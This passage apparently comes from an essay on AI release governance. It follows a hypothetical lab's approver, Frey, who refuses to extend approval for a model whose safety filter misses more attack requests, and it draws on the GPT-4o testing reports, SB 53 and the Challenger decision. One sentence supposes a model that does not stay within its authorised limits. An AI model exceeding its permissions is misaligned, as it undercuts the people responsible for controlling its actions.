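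The duress key uses the same idea as the fake credential, but the lab keeps the deception secret only until Frey is safe. The lab then adds a signed explanation to the log so that an auditor doesn't count her false approval as a real one. The duress key won't work against a coercer with access to the gate, who could look up which key is the false one.

### Safety tests and launch dates

The reports about AI labs mostly concern deadlines. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

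This doesn't show that an approver signed unwillingly or that GPT-4o was unsafe. But a fixed launch date puts testers in a position similar to Lund's, because the launch goes ahead unless someone proves that the model is dangerous. If a week is too short to establish that the model is safe, it may also be too short to prove that it is dangerous. Aldermoor can avoid this problem by announcing a date only after the approvers have signed.

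Now imagine a lab that does the opposite and drops a release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do.

In that case the lab would have put the test results ahead of the launch plan, which is what a release process is for. But if the lab only announced the decision, an outsider couldn't tell who had refused, whether anyone had pressed them to change their mind, or whether commercial reasons had played a part. A signed refusal would at least show who refused and the reasons they gave.

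### Protection for people who refuse

Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. The company updated it internally in February 2026 and announced the changes in March. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could be valuable because someone who only suspects that a release skipped a step may not want to accuse a colleague. The 2025 version of the scaling policy had also promised a way to take reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the company's two approvers, to the board.

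Such a policy depends on the company applying it to its own executives. California's SB 53 gives legal protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates.

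SB 53 would probably cover Frey if Aldermoor were in California. Whether it would cover Joan Pritchard, the general counsel, is less clear, although her job as an approver is a good argument that it should. SB 53 protects people who report a problem but, unlike the aviation law, doesn't directly forbid pressing someone to sign. A chief executive who only hints at Frey's bonus may therefore not have broken it. But if he releases Moor-2 with two approvals when the lab's published framework requires three, Frey can report a violation and the law protects her.

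### Frey refuses

Moor-2's approval expires on 2 June. In late May the product team opens request 131 to extend it. Karim Benali, who tests the filter on Frey's team, has found that it now misses 9 of 60 attack requests, up from 2 of 60 in March. Frey refuses to sign the extension.

The chief executive phones Frey that afternoon. When she doesn't change her mind, he asks her deputy to sign, because the register allows the deputy to stand in for her for up to 14 days. But that rule is for absences, and Frey is at her desk. Aldermoor also needs a rule that a stand-in can't approve a request the office holder has refused, and the gate should enforce it. Otherwise the chief executive can take a refused request to the next signer, as Thiokol did when McDonald refused to sign and Kilminster signed instead.

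The refusal goes into the log like an approval:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 131, extension of the Moor-2 approval |
| Decision | Refused: D. Frey, 27 May 2027, 14:05 UTC |
| Reason | The filter misses 9 of 60 attack requests; the limit set in March was 3 |
| What would change the decision | A new filter that meets the March limit |
| Objections from staff | K. Benali: the filter fails mainly in long conversations, which the March tests didn't cover |
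| Requests to reconsider | Chief executive, by phone, 27 May, 16:30 |
| Sent to | The other approvers, the board and the outside evaluator |

The last field deals with the failure at NASA, where the people responsible for the launch never heard that anyone had objected. Benali's objection appears in his own words because his manager might leave out the awkward part in a summary. Goh asks each tester for a written view before the approvers meet. Reinartz asked for objections on a conference call, after Thiokol's managers had announced their decision, and nobody spoke.

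Frey can still change her mind, but her first refusal stays in the log, and she has to write down what she has learned since. This requirement wouldn't have guaranteed a different decision in 1986, because Mason could have cited the tests on damaged O-rings. But with that entry in the log, Aldrich could have asked Boisjoly whether the tests answered his concern about the cold.

With the security post still vacant and Bielak excluded, the lab needs Frey's signature, so her refusal stops the extension. On 2 June the gate moves the customers back to the older model. If Aldermoor had a fourth eligible approver, the other three could approve the extension without her under the 3-of-5 rule, but they would first have to answer her reasons in the record.

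The chief executive could still punish her at the next salary review. Aldermoor therefore has the board set the approvers' pay and decide any dismissal, and tells the outside evaluator whenever an approver leaves within a year of refusing. The board also appoints new approvers, because a chief executive who chose them could pick people who would sign off without being pressured.
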